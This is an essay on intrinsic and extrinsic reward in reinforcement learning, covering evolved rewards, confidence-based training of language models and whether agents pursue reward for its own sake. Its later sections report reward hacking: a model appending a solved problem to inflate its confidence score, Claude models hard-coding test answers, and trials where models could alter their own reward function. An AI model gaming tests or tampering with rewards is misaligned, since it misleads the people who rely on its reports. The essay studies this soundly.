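Singh and colleagues conclude from these experiments that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Evolution makes an activity rewarding to the extent that the reward helps the animal to succeed. Eating and sex are closely tied to reproductive success, and people call the rewards for them extrinsic. Play and exploration contribute less directly, through what the animal learns, and people call their rewards intrinsic. Strictly speaking, even sex only predicts evolutionary success, so every primary reward is a stand-in to some degree. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis place rewards on a scale according to the "directness and complexity" of the link between the rewarded behaviour and evolutionary success.

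This account explains why play feels rewarding even when an animal has never gained anything by it, without the separate drive that Hull's followers had to add for each new observation. It also explains why so many intrinsic rewards concern the agent's own memory and predictions. An animal's surroundings differ from one life to the next, but its basic equipment stays the same, so signals from that equipment are a reliable basis for evolved rewards.

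Distance from reproductive success doesn't fit well with what psychologists mean by "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", though. Money is the standard extrinsic motive, yet people have to earn it, keep it and exchange it for something before it helps them pass on their genes, and for most of human evolution it didn't exist. If motives were more intrinsic the further they were from reproductive success, money would be at least as intrinsic as play.

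A defender could answer that the scale ranks only primary rewards, and that money is a secondary reward whose value people learn. This reading is fair, since the framework is about what evolution builds in. But it leaves out pay, grades and prizes, which are most of the extrinsic motivators psychologists study. A theory of the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation should cover them.

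The labels in the 2009 article don't depend on a behaviour's distance from fitness either. Singh and colleagues present the penalty for thirst as an extrinsic reward and the reward for opening boxes as an intrinsic one. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness by itself, and both matter only because they make eating possible. If anything, opening a box is closer to fitness, because the creature can eat on the next step, whereas after drinking it may have to cross the grid. In the version where food appears late, thousands of steps separate opening boxes from eating, but the reward is still called intrinsic when food is available throughout. The labels seem to come from what each behaviour resembles. Drinking meets one of Hull's basic needs, and opening boxes resembles the play of Harlow's monkeys.

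Ryan and Deci's distinction is between wanting an activity and wanting a consequence separable from it. Which of these a person wants can vary while the distance from fitness stays the same. People can eat for the pleasure of eating or work to earn a meal, and they can solve puzzles for fun or for a dollar each. Distance from fitness also doesn't explain why a deadline should reduce interest in a puzzle, or why a promised prize should reduce it more than a surprise prize. This distance may well describe where our interests come from, but we can't use it to determine which of them a person is acting on, or how.

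### What the experiments can show about evolution

The searches were also very small, since a reward function was only four numbers in the thirst experiment and two in the corridor experiment. The researchers included the bonus for actions not taken recently because they expected it to produce the kind of exploration the bird needed. They also chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would work better than waiting. Both choices are reasonable in a demonstration, but they mean that the search could select an interest in boxes or neglected corridors only after the researchers had made that interest available.

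In the experiments, fitness was the number of meals an agent ate, and agents didn't mate or compete. The results show that a reward for play can benefit an agent with certain limits in certain environments. Whether monkeys came to like puzzles for this reason is a historical question that an exhaustive search on a grid can't settle. The researchers say they wanted to show how general the framework is, not to model any particular evolutionary process.

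In principle, the framework could still be tested on animals. It implies that a species' inborn tastes should depend on its limits as well as its needs. If Sorg's example of the fish and worms applies to animals, short-lived animals should take less pleasure in activities that require long practice than longer-lived animals with similar diets do. Biologists would have to separate this effect from many other differences between species, but the prediction is more specific than the claim that curiosity is useful.

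### From exhaustive search to learned rewards

Trying every candidate is impractical once a reward function has more than a few parts, so later researchers looked for better search methods. Niekum used genetic programming, which keeps the best of a population of small programs and varies them to produce the next generation. Each program was a reward function for the creature that needs food and water. Given the same two facts as before, hunger and thirst, the evolved programs beat the best of the 3,240 earlier candidates, partly because they weren't limited to a fixed list of numbers.

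The programs did slightly better still when they could also use the creature's position, though this extra input made the search much larger and slowed progress for roughly the first ten generations. Adding two or four meaningless random numbers as further inputs slowed progress relatively little, because the process soon produced programs that ignored them. This slightly weakens the objection that the researchers had picked out the relevant features in advance.

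Another approach has the agent adjust its own reward function during its lifetime, without an outer search over many lifetimes. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that repeatedly makes small changes to the reward function in the direction that should improve the agent's results on the designer's measure of success. The method is mathematically guaranteed to converge.

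*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* applies the idea to ordinary engineering tasks. It defines the optimal intrinsic reward as the one that brings an agent the most extrinsic reward when the agent learns from it. Extrinsic reward here means task reward, such as points in a game, and it takes the place of fitness. The term therefore has a different meaning than in the earlier experiments, where rewards for eating and for opening boxes were both stand-ins for success, though one was more closely tied to it than the other. Here extrinsic reward is the measure of success, so it is not a stand-in.

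Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learned reward functions over many lifetimes with what engineers call a meta-gradient. In outline, let $\theta$ be the numbers that determine the agent's policy and $\eta$ the numbers that determine its reward function. The agent first takes a learning step to increase its intrinsic return $J_{\text{int}}$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{int}}(\theta, \eta)$$

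The new policy $\theta'$ depends on $\eta$, because a different reward function would have taught the agent something different. We can therefore ask how a small change in $\eta$ would have altered the agent's later success $J$ at the real task, and move $\eta$ in the direction that helps:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

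The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two steps. The advantage of this method over trying 54,000 candidates is that every life indicates the direction of the next step.

Zheng and colleagues found that learned rewards can store knowledge about when to explore and when to exploit what the agent already knows. These rewards also worked for other kinds of learning agents, and in environments where actions had different effects from those in training. Because a reward specifies what to aim for rather than how to act, each new agent can work out how to achieve it. A finished policy becomes wrong when the effects of actions change.

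If different agents share some limits, this is compatible with Sorg's finding that the best reward function depends on the agent. For instance, any newborn learner starts out ignorant of its surroundings, so a reward that encourages useful exploration can help many learners. But a reward that makes up for one agent's missing memory might be useless, or even harmful, to an agent that remembers well.

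### Evolution without a score

In all this work, somebody still defines success and computes it. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) used no such measure in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Their agents move around a simulated two-dimensional world, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and by staying alive. An agent is more likely to have a child when it has plenty of energy, and more likely to die when it has little energy or is old. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with random changes, starts with an untrained policy, and learns during its life. A reward function spreads if the agents that have it leave more descendants.

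The reward function has two inherited weights:

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

Here $n$ is the number of food items the agent eats in a step and $|a|$ is how forcefully it moves. The two researchers expected a positive weight for food, like the pleasure of eating, and a negative weight for movement, like fatigue. The weights began close to zero and could range from −10 to 10. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

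As Kanagawa and Doya expected, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs but became strongly positive in the other two. Agents in those two runs were rewarded for moving, even though movement used up energy they needed. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this reward helps newborn agents, which have to explore before they have ever eaten, but becomes a handicap once an agent has learned to find food. They think a more realistic model might let rewards change between childhood and adulthood.

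Some of Hull's critics had proposed a drive for activity for its own sake, and the positive weight closely resembles one. The researchers didn't select for it and had expected the opposite. This result is better evidence than the earlier searches that evolution can produce such a reward, although the researchers made movement one of the two things a reward could depend on. With only five runs, chance may also explain part of the split.

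The evolved weights also depended on the environment. When the feeding area moved from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. In a smaller world, where food was easy to find, neither weight evolved much. Agents survived well enough there with almost any reward function, so there was little selection for a better one. When Kanagawa and Doya added poor or poisonous food, the weights for those foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. An evolved reward tracks evolutionary success only where the reward makes enough difference to which agents survive.

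Two stable outcomes in the same world also fit badly with the idea of a single optimal reward function. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) object more generally to describing evolution as a search for the best solution. They argue that evolution has no goal. An animal only has to survive long enough to reproduce, which many different designs can do. They borrow Herbert Simon's word "satisfice", which means settling for what is good enough. On this view, the $\arg\max$ formula describes an ideal that evolution neither aims at nor needs to reach.

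Singh and his co-authors could accept most of this. They note that their argument only needs a reward function to be better than its rivals, not optimal. But the objection weakens any inference from the formula to real animals. Even if a biologist could calculate the best reward function for a monkey, the monkey might have one that was just good enough.

Hamidi and Deacon also question whether rewards must take generations to evolve. They draw on theories in which patterns of brain activity are copied with variations, compete, and survive if they lead to good solutions, much as the immune system selects antibodies against substances that none of an animal's ancestors met. If some of those patterns acted as reward functions, a brain could try out and replace its rewards within one lifetime. The two searches would run at the same time in the same animal, and a reward could be new to an individual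 without being a learned predictor of food or safety. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical, but models suggest that known kinds of change in the connections between neurons could support them.

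## Is an intrinsic reward anything more than a reward computed inside the agent?

The simplest way to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards is by whether the agent produces them itself or receives them from outside, which requires deciding where the agent ends. Barto considers two places to draw this boundary, and neither separates curiosity from hunger.

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and another for its environment. The environment contains a critic, which turns each state into a reward signal, so every reward, even a bonus for novelty, reaches the agent from outside. Barto thinks this is why many people assumed that reinforcement learning could deal only with extrinsic motivation.

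He replies that the agent in the diagram is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. Everything else counts as its environment, including the rest of the animal's brain and body. He therefore redraws the diagram with two environments. The external one is the outside world, and the internal one contains the critic. The learner and the internal environment together make up what we normally call the organism, so every reward signal comes from inside the organism. A food pellet is in the outside world, but the signal that makes a rat come back for more arises in the rat's brain.

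Most rewards depend on both objects in the world and activity inside the animal, so Barto also rejects the idea that objects trigger extrinsic rewards and internal activity alone triggers intrinsic ones. Water is rewarding mainly to a thirsty animal. In a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, rats learned to run down an alley for food while they were hungry, and ran more slowly as soon as they had eaten enough beforehand. Curiosity also depends on both, since the surprising object is in the world and the expectation it violates is in the animal's memory. Barto ranks rewards by their distance from evolutionary success instead of by location, but this ranking also has problems.

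In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning often treat "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". But a motive can be internal without being intrinsic, as Leah's guilt about her essays was.

### Moving the reward across the boundary

There is also a mathematical reason why location can't be what matters. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A count bonus seems different because it depends on the agent's history. Suppose an agent has visited the bare room three times but never the lever room. With $\beta = 1$, it gets a reward of 1 for entering the lever room and then $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for going back to the bare room. Much later, the same move back might bring only 0.1.

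We can turn this into an ordinary reward by including the counts in the state. Let $s$ be the room and $n$ the list of counts, and call the pair $x = (s, n)$ the enlarged state. The agent starts in (bare; 3, 0), moves to (lever; 3, 1) and returns to (bare; 4, 1). The counts change by a fixed rule, so the enlarged state contains everything we need to work out what can happen next. The reward is now

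$$R(x, a, x') = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n'(s')}},$$

where $n'(s')$ is the count for the new room in the new list. This is a function of the next state, like a reward for reaching a door.

If the agent chooses its actions in the same way under both descriptions, each sequence of rooms has the same probability in both and brings the same rewards. The expected return and the best way to behave are therefore the same whether the robot stores the counts in its own memory or a person in the corridor keeps them and sends the bonus by radio.

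The same method works for other bonuses. For a prediction-error bonus, we add the world model to the state, and for learning progress, we add the record of past errors. If a reward depends on anything else in the agent's past, we can add the whole history. Barto allows a robot's memories, environment model and current policy to count as parts of the learner's environment.

Enlarging the state matters if the learner has to use the enlarged state. The counts only go up, so the agent would never be in the same enlarged state twice, and a Q-learning table with one entry per state would be useless. In practice, the agent usually learns a value for each room while the reward for entering it keeps changing, which, as Baldassarre notes, can make learning harder. But both problems depend on what information the learner receives, not on where the reward is calculated.

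The argument also doesn't show that all rewards are alike, because different rewards require adding different things to the state. A reward for food requires adding hunger, while a prediction-error bonus requires adding everything the agent has learned to predict. Dependence on the past isn't enough to make a reward intrinsic, since even a robot's battery level depends on everything the robot has done since it last charged.

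A better criterion has to identify the right kind of dependence, and four rewards make good test cases. A designer might reward a robot for keeping its battery charged, or for entering rooms it has rarely visited. A company might train a language model with a reward model, a second network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people will like. It might instead reward the language model for being confident in its own answers. A computer inside the system can calculate all four rewards.

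### Does it matter what the signals mean?

In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) tried to express psychologists' accounts in terms of reinforcement learning and found those accounts "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent". Their follow-up article bases a definition on Berlyne's collative properties, such as novelty and surprise. It defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information means. The agent may compare things it senses now with each other, or with what it remembers or expected. A reward isn't intrinsic under this definition if it relies on knowing that a particular sensor measures energy, temperature or colour.

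Suppose a technician swaps the cables of a robot's battery gauge and thermometer before anyone switches the robot on. If the robot's reward is its prediction error, it will explore as it would have otherwise, because its program treats both readings as numbers to predict. If its reward is a high reading on the battery channel, it will try to get warm.

So the battery reward is not intrinsic by this definition. The count bonus is, because counting only requires the program to recognise when a state comes up again. The reward model's scores are not intrinsic, for the same reason as the battery reward. They would become useless if we consistently replaced every English word with a different one, since the model has learned what people think of answers in English.

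Oudeyer and Kaplan sort the rewards that meet their definition into three groups, including knowledge-based and competence-based rewards. Knowledge-based rewards depend on what the agent knows or expects. They put prediction error, learning progress and empowerment in this group. Competence-based rewards compare a goal the agent sets itself with what it achieves. Some of these are odd, such as a reward that could increase the further the agent falls short of its goal, which would make it choose the goals it is worst at.

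Morphological rewards compare signals that arrive at about the same time, without using anything the agent has learned. One of them rewards synchrony between sensors. For sensors $X$ and $Y$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)}{H(X, Y)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, as in the formula for empowerment. The reward for this pair of sensors is $C/d$, where $C$ is a constant. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time. If they are independent, $d$ is $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$ and the reward is $C$. If they match 90% of the time, $d$ falls to about 0.64 and the reward rises to about $1.57\,C$.

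An intrinsic reward also does not have to encourage exploration. If $E$ is the agent's prediction error and $C$ is a constant, the reward $C \times E$ favours surprise and $C/E$ favours familiarity. With $C = 1$, a fall in error from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the first reward from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the second from 2 to 10. An agent that seeks familiarity might settle permanently in the bare room, but Oudeyer and Kaplan would still call both rewards intrinsic.

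The weak point of their definition is that it lets the designer choose which signals the reward is computed from. The designer may use only some of the robot's sensors, and a signal can be as specific as whether the camera image contains a face. Someone who wants a sociable robot could therefore give it a novelty bonus for faces alone. They would have chosen that signal for its meaning, even though the formula doesn't depend on what the signal means.

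### What is the reward for?

Baldassarre defines extrinsic and intrinsic motivations by their functions. Extrinsic motivations lead an animal to material resources such as food, or lead a robot to achieve its user's goals. Intrinsic motivations lead to knowledge and skills, which usually become useful only later.

Baldassarre also describes a mechanism for the motivations he considers most typical, which he calls epistemic. One part of the brain or control program acquires knowledge, and another measures how much it has acquired or how fast that knowledge is growing. This measurement guides behaviour or further learning. For example, the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, responds strongly to an unfamiliar object. This response makes other neurons release dopamine into the hippocampus, which helps it store a memory of the object.

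Count bonuses and empowerment don't measure knowledge, but they help an agent learn, so Baldassarre puts them in a separate class of "other" intrinsic motivations. The battery reward secures a resource and the reward model serves the user's goals, so both are extrinsic.

Researchers can test whether a reward has the function Baldassarre describes. In the REAL competition, a simulated robot arm with a camera first plays with objects, without any goal or reward from the organisers. The organisers then ask it to arrange the objects in particular ways. A robot that learned useful skills from its play should do better.

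The function of a reward depends on how people use it. Suppose a security firm wants a robot to keep visiting every room in a building. A bonus for visiting rarely visited rooms rewards the robot for doing its job, so it should count as extrinsic. The same bonus would be intrinsic in a robot whose designers wanted it to learn its way around, even if the two robots ran identical code and took identical routes.

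### What information may the reward use?

Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. For example, suppose a simulated robot has to find a door behind a wall. The simulator contains the distance to the door, so a program could reward the robot for getting closer. But the robot can't see the door, so the reward would not be intrinsic. Belikov is interested in rewards that work in many environments, and a designer would have to redesign this reward for each new building.

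The count bonus meets Belikov's condition, while the reward model does not, because it contains information from human ratings that the language model never observed. But the battery reward also meets the condition, since a robot can read its own gauge.

Many task rewards would also meet the condition. Video games often show the score on the screen, so a program could read the digits and reward the agent whenever they went up. That would still be the task reward, even though the agent observed everything needed to calculate it. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* also requires the reward to be independent of advance knowledge about the task. This rules out the game score, because the designer has to know that those digits are the score. With this addition, the condition is close to Oudeyer and Kaplan's rule against relying on what signals mean.

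### A language model rewarded for confidence

Confidence is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained language models on maths problems with confidence as the only reward. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

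$$r = -\frac{1}{L\,V} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\,(V\,p_{ij})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25 at a position, the reward for that position is 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. The reward is the same whichever token has the 0.97, so a confident wrong answer can receive as much reward as a confident correct one.

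The model wrote seven answers to each problem. The training algorithm compared each answer's self-certainty with the average of the seven, and made the model more likely to write answers that scored above average. Zhao and colleagues used the same algorithm that other researchers use to reward correct answers, and changed only the reward. The table shows the results for the model Qwen2.5-3B.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for confidence |
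|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

Confidence worked almost as well as correct answers in maths. It worked better in programming, although the training problems were all maths.

Part of the gain in maths may be a matter of presentation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained the same model with this type of reward and checked the correctness and format of its answers separately. Before training, 291 of about 500 answers were right, but only 260 were both right and in the required format. After 20 training steps the figures were 289 and 288, so the model had learned to present its answers properly but not to solve more problems. After 40 steps, only 261 were right. (The paper gives this total as 235, but its own breakdown adds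 up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones.)

During training, the model also used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, which often mark a change of direction in an argument. Zhang and colleagues think that training first reduced the model's overanalysis of problems and then made it overconfident in its first idea. The method brought little improvement to models already trained to follow instructions.

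Further training can destroy a model's accuracy. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Zhao's method to the model Qwen3-1.7B. After 30 steps, its accuracy was 73.43% and its self-certainty was 55.03. After 80 steps, its self-certainty had risen to 61.54, but its accuracy had fallen to zero.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the collapse by what they call sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already prefers. In their simplest example, the reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often. If it gives that answer with probability $p$, the best it can do under this reward is to raise the probability to

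$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80 after one full round and 0.92 after two, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so accuracy rises if the model's most probable answers are mostly right, but its mistakes become more probable if those answers are mostly wrong.

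He et al. also trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using another measure of confidence. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. This sharpening could still help with other problems. After training on any one of six problems that it kept getting wrong, the model could solve two others that it had failed before. Training on a large set of problems eventually collapsed, after about 1,000 steps even at the most stable settings they found, and was less likely to collapse on small sets.

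A confidence reward also goes wrong easily because the same network writes the answer and supplies the probabilities for scoring it. Training can therefore increase the reward without improving the answer. In Barto's diagram, the critic is outside the learner so that the learner cannot completely control its rewards.

Zhao and colleagues kept the scorer separate by using a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which increased its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when they used the model's own current confidence as the score. However, Lu and colleagues' results show that this doesn't reliably prevent a collapse.

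Lu and colleagues' method is more selective. It ranks the tokens in each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten levels of the ranking. An answer beats another if it is more certain on at least eight levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. On Qwen3-1.7B, the final model averaged 45.29% over twelve tests, up from 39.18% before training. The best version from Zhao's method averaged 43.46%, but Lu and colleagues needed correct answers to tell when it performed best.

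He et al. call rewards intrinsic if they come from the model's own outputs, and external if they come from something like a compiler or a proof checker. A proof checker is external even if it runs on the same computer as the model, because its verdict on a proof does not depend on what the model has learned.

### What is left of the distinction?

The table compares the verdicts. Its last column applies the feature that separates the proof checker from confidence.

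| Reward | Computed inside the system? | Ignores what signals mean? (Oudeyer and Kaplan) | Serves knowledge and skill? (Baldassarre) | Uses only what the agent observes? (Belikov) | Depends on what the agent has learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery level | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Visit count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | Yes | No | No | No | No |
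| Model's own confidence | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if its lifetime includes its training on text | Yes |

All three published definitions agree about the visit count and the reward model. Confidence is a doubtful case under Baldassarre's definition because it gives the model no new information and usually serves the user's goal of getting better answers. However, the model did become better at programming, a skill nobody was training.

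In a loose sense, almost any reward depends on learning. A pupil who has learned more, for example, will usually get a higher exam mark. For a stricter test, suppose two agents differ only in what they have learned. They are in the same situation, with equally full batteries, and take the same action with the same result. If they can still receive different rewards, the reward depends on learning in the relevant sense. Exam marks fail this test because two pupils who hand in the same answers get the same mark. A prediction-error bonus passes, since pulling the lever surprises only the agent that hasn't learned how the lamps work. So does a reward based on a language model's confidence, because two models can have different confidence in the same answer.

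Unlike location, this property doesn't change when we relabel parts of the agent as environment. Even if we described each agent's knowledge as part of the environment and calculated the reward on a computer in another country, the two agents would still receive different rewards. Barto comes close to this idea when he says that the distinction is still useful for reminding designers that a reward can depend on what a robot has learned and remembers.

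This test excludes some rewards that engineers call intrinsic. Two agents at the same lever have the same empowerment, even if only one knows what the lever does. The reward for synchrony depends only on current signals. The visit count is borderline because a record of visits is a kind of memory, as Baldassarre acknowledges, but it doesn't measure how much the agent learned on those visits. These rewards may encourage exploration or produce useful skills without measuring what the agent knows.

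Rewards that depend on what an agent has learned can also differ in what they lead it to seek. One of the confidence rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested is the average of $\log p$ over the tokens the model wrote. The "curiosity" bonus in *CDE* is the same average with a minus sign. Both depend on what the model has learned, but the confidence reward favors text to which the model assigns high probability, while the bonus favors less probable text.

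A payment can also depend on what the learner already knew. Suppose a father pays each of his two daughters a pound for every point by which her score on a weekly test improves. If both give the same answers this week, one can still earn more because she knew less last week. An engineer who gave a robot the same reward for learning progress would call it intrinsic, but if a daughter studies for the money, Deci and Ryan would call her motivation extrinsic.

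## Can a reinforcement learner do anything for its own sake?

As the father's payment shows, we can't tell what a learner is aiming for from the formula for its reward. To find out whether a robot rewarded for learning progress practises for the sake of practising, we have to look at its motives, if it has any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two ways of describing intrinsic value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that the two phrases belong to different distinctions. One is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. The other is between valuing a thing as a final end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means to something else.

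Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* discusses at length one of Korsgaard's examples, a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they don't want it only to keep warm. But nobody would care about coats if people never felt the cold, and a mink coat's appeal also depends on economics and symbolism. People can want the coat for its own sake even though its value comes from outside it.

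The psychologists' "intrinsic" resembles the final end in Korsgaard's second distinction. A child can treat a puzzle as a final end even though her interest in it depends on feeling free. Engineers call a reward intrinsic when the agent computes it. That use refers to a source, as in Korsgaard's first distinction, but matches it only poorly, because Korsgaard asks whether value comes from the thing and the engineers ask whether a signal comes from the agent. A room is new only in relation to where the agent has been, so the value of its novelty is extrinsic by Korsgaard's test. The agent might still pursue new rooms as final ends.

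Tucker objects that the coat cannot have final value, because its value depends on the value of something else, such as warmth. That objection concerns what coats are worth, but people can want things in ways that don't match their worth. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, mentions the miser, who values money for its own sake although it is only good for what it buys. We can therefore ask whether a machine pursues new rooms as ends without deciding whether they are worth visiting.

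### Does a curious agent explore for the bonus?

A courier who earns a pound per parcel delivers parcels for the money. Similarly, an agent that receives a bonus for each new room seems to explore for the sake of the bonus. If the designer attached the bonus to old rooms instead, the agent would learn to visit those. On this view, its exploration is instrumental. The same objection would apply to any reinforcement learner, since all of them learn from a reward.

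People sometimes make a similar claim about humans, that whatever we do because it is pleasant we do only as a means to pleasure. Korsgaard argues that this claim comes from confusing the two distinctions. Pleasure may make an activity good even if the person doesn't do it for the sake of pleasure. Similarly, the bonus might explain why the agent explores even if the agent doesn't explore for the sake of the bonus.

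Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the case for this second possibility. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$, the program changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

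This update makes the action more likely in that state, by an amount that depends on the reward. Suppose an agent in a hallway is equally likely to enter a new room or stay put, and its policy stores one number for each option. With $\alpha = 1$, one visit that earns a bonus of 1 raises the probability of entering from 50% to about 73%. The bonus determines the size of the change, but the policy takes only the state as input, and neither of its two numbers represents the bonus.

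Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. When someone eats pizza with friends, the thoughts that led there are mostly about the friends and where the shop is, and few are about reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin has likewise been processing rubbish and bins. If it later discovers that a button produces the reward, it will not necessarily want to press it, because its training strengthened the pursuit of tidiness rather than reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for reproductive success and produced animals that mostly want other things.

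This means we can't infer that an agent aims at reward just because reward trained it, but it doesn't show that a curious agent aims at new rooms. In one of Turner's examples, an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, which is also the only red object around. Training then favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking the goal. Similarly, if the new rooms in a building were always dark, an agent trained with a novelty bonus might learn to seek the dark. It would then be exploring neither for the bonus nor for the sake of novelty.

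The essay also suggests a test. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward, regardless of its internal workings. A curious agent could be tested by offering it a choice between a bonus for returning to an old room and a new room with no bonus.

### A habit and some plans

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that Sutton and Barto's textbook compares learners without a model of their environment to animals acting out of habit, and learners with a model to goal-directed animals. The two kinds of learner perform differently on the test.

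Q-learning belongs to the first kind. Turner's argument fits it less neatly than it fits policy-gradient methods, because every entry in a Q-learner's table is an estimate of future reward. Suppose a robot has learned a high value for the door to the lever room, and its designer then moves the bonus to the bare room while the robot watches. The robot will still choose the lever room, because its table changes only when it tries a door and gets a reward. It can't be going there as a means to the bonus, since it has no belief about where the bonus is. But it isn't going there for the sake of the room either, since its table records only how good each door has been and nothing about what lies behind it. So the objection fails for this robot, but we still have no reason to think the robot has a final end.

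*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes a planner called R-Max. It keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each state. Before acting, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

Suppose R-Max can enter a new room for a reward of 1 or press a button that sends 10 to its reward channel. It treats anything it hasn't tried enough as highly rewarding, so sooner or later it will press the button. From then on its table contains a 10 for the button, and it stops exploring. This doesn't show that it explored only for the reward, because it doesn't represent why the button produces reward. If someone cut the button's wire in front of it, R-Max would press again, because its table would still contain the 10.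 A planner that also modelled the wiring would stop at once and look for another way to get the signal, so it would clearly be exploring for the reward.

A third planner could apply a fixed scoring rule to the situations it predicts, such as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the place where it would end up. It may know that the button sends a 10 down the wire. But pressing it would leave the robot standing at a panel it has seen 100 times, which scores 0.1, while the new room scores 1, so it goes to the new room. The score measures how much the planner prefers being there and isn't something it gets from the room, much as a diner's ranking of dishes measures preferences but isn't what the diner eats for. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* makes the related point that an agent that plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but generally not to maximise its reward signal.

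So the agent with the most explicit reward function can also be the one with the clearest final end. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx describes two competing demands on reward. It should be simple enough to serve as an innate signal for learning, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. The planner's fixed scoring rule meets the second demand, and the reward signal it receives plays no part in its choices. The Q-learner uses reward as a signal for learning, but it may not be trying to achieve anything.

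We can't tell which case we have from the name of the training method alone. A network trained by policy gradients can learn to plan internally, and some networks receive their past rewards as input and can take them into account when choosing actions.

### Do trained models seek reward?

Language models also undercut part of Turner's original argument. In 2022 Turner reasoned that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that training on human ratings may well strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has.

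Models released in 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes game the tests on programming tasks, often by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, but the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may find an unintended way of doing whatever earns reward, or it may pursue the reward value itself, for instance by rewriting the code that computes it. Writing in the test answers is the first kind. It is consistent with a model whose goal is reward, but also with one whose goal is to pass tests or to finish quickly.

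There is less evidence on the second kind. Anthropic researchers led versions of Claude step by step toward more serious cheating, then gave them a chance to alter their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, so learning to game tests doesn't readily lead a model to tamper with its reward function. But a model could care a great deal about reward and never alter the function, because the usual way to get a high reward is to do what the grader likes.

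A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is aiming at reward or at the task itself. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be aiming at reward, but it may also be using the word loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, or treating reward as a means to some other goal. A better test would give the model many clear choices between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward. It would also check that any preference came from training and not from the model's instructions.

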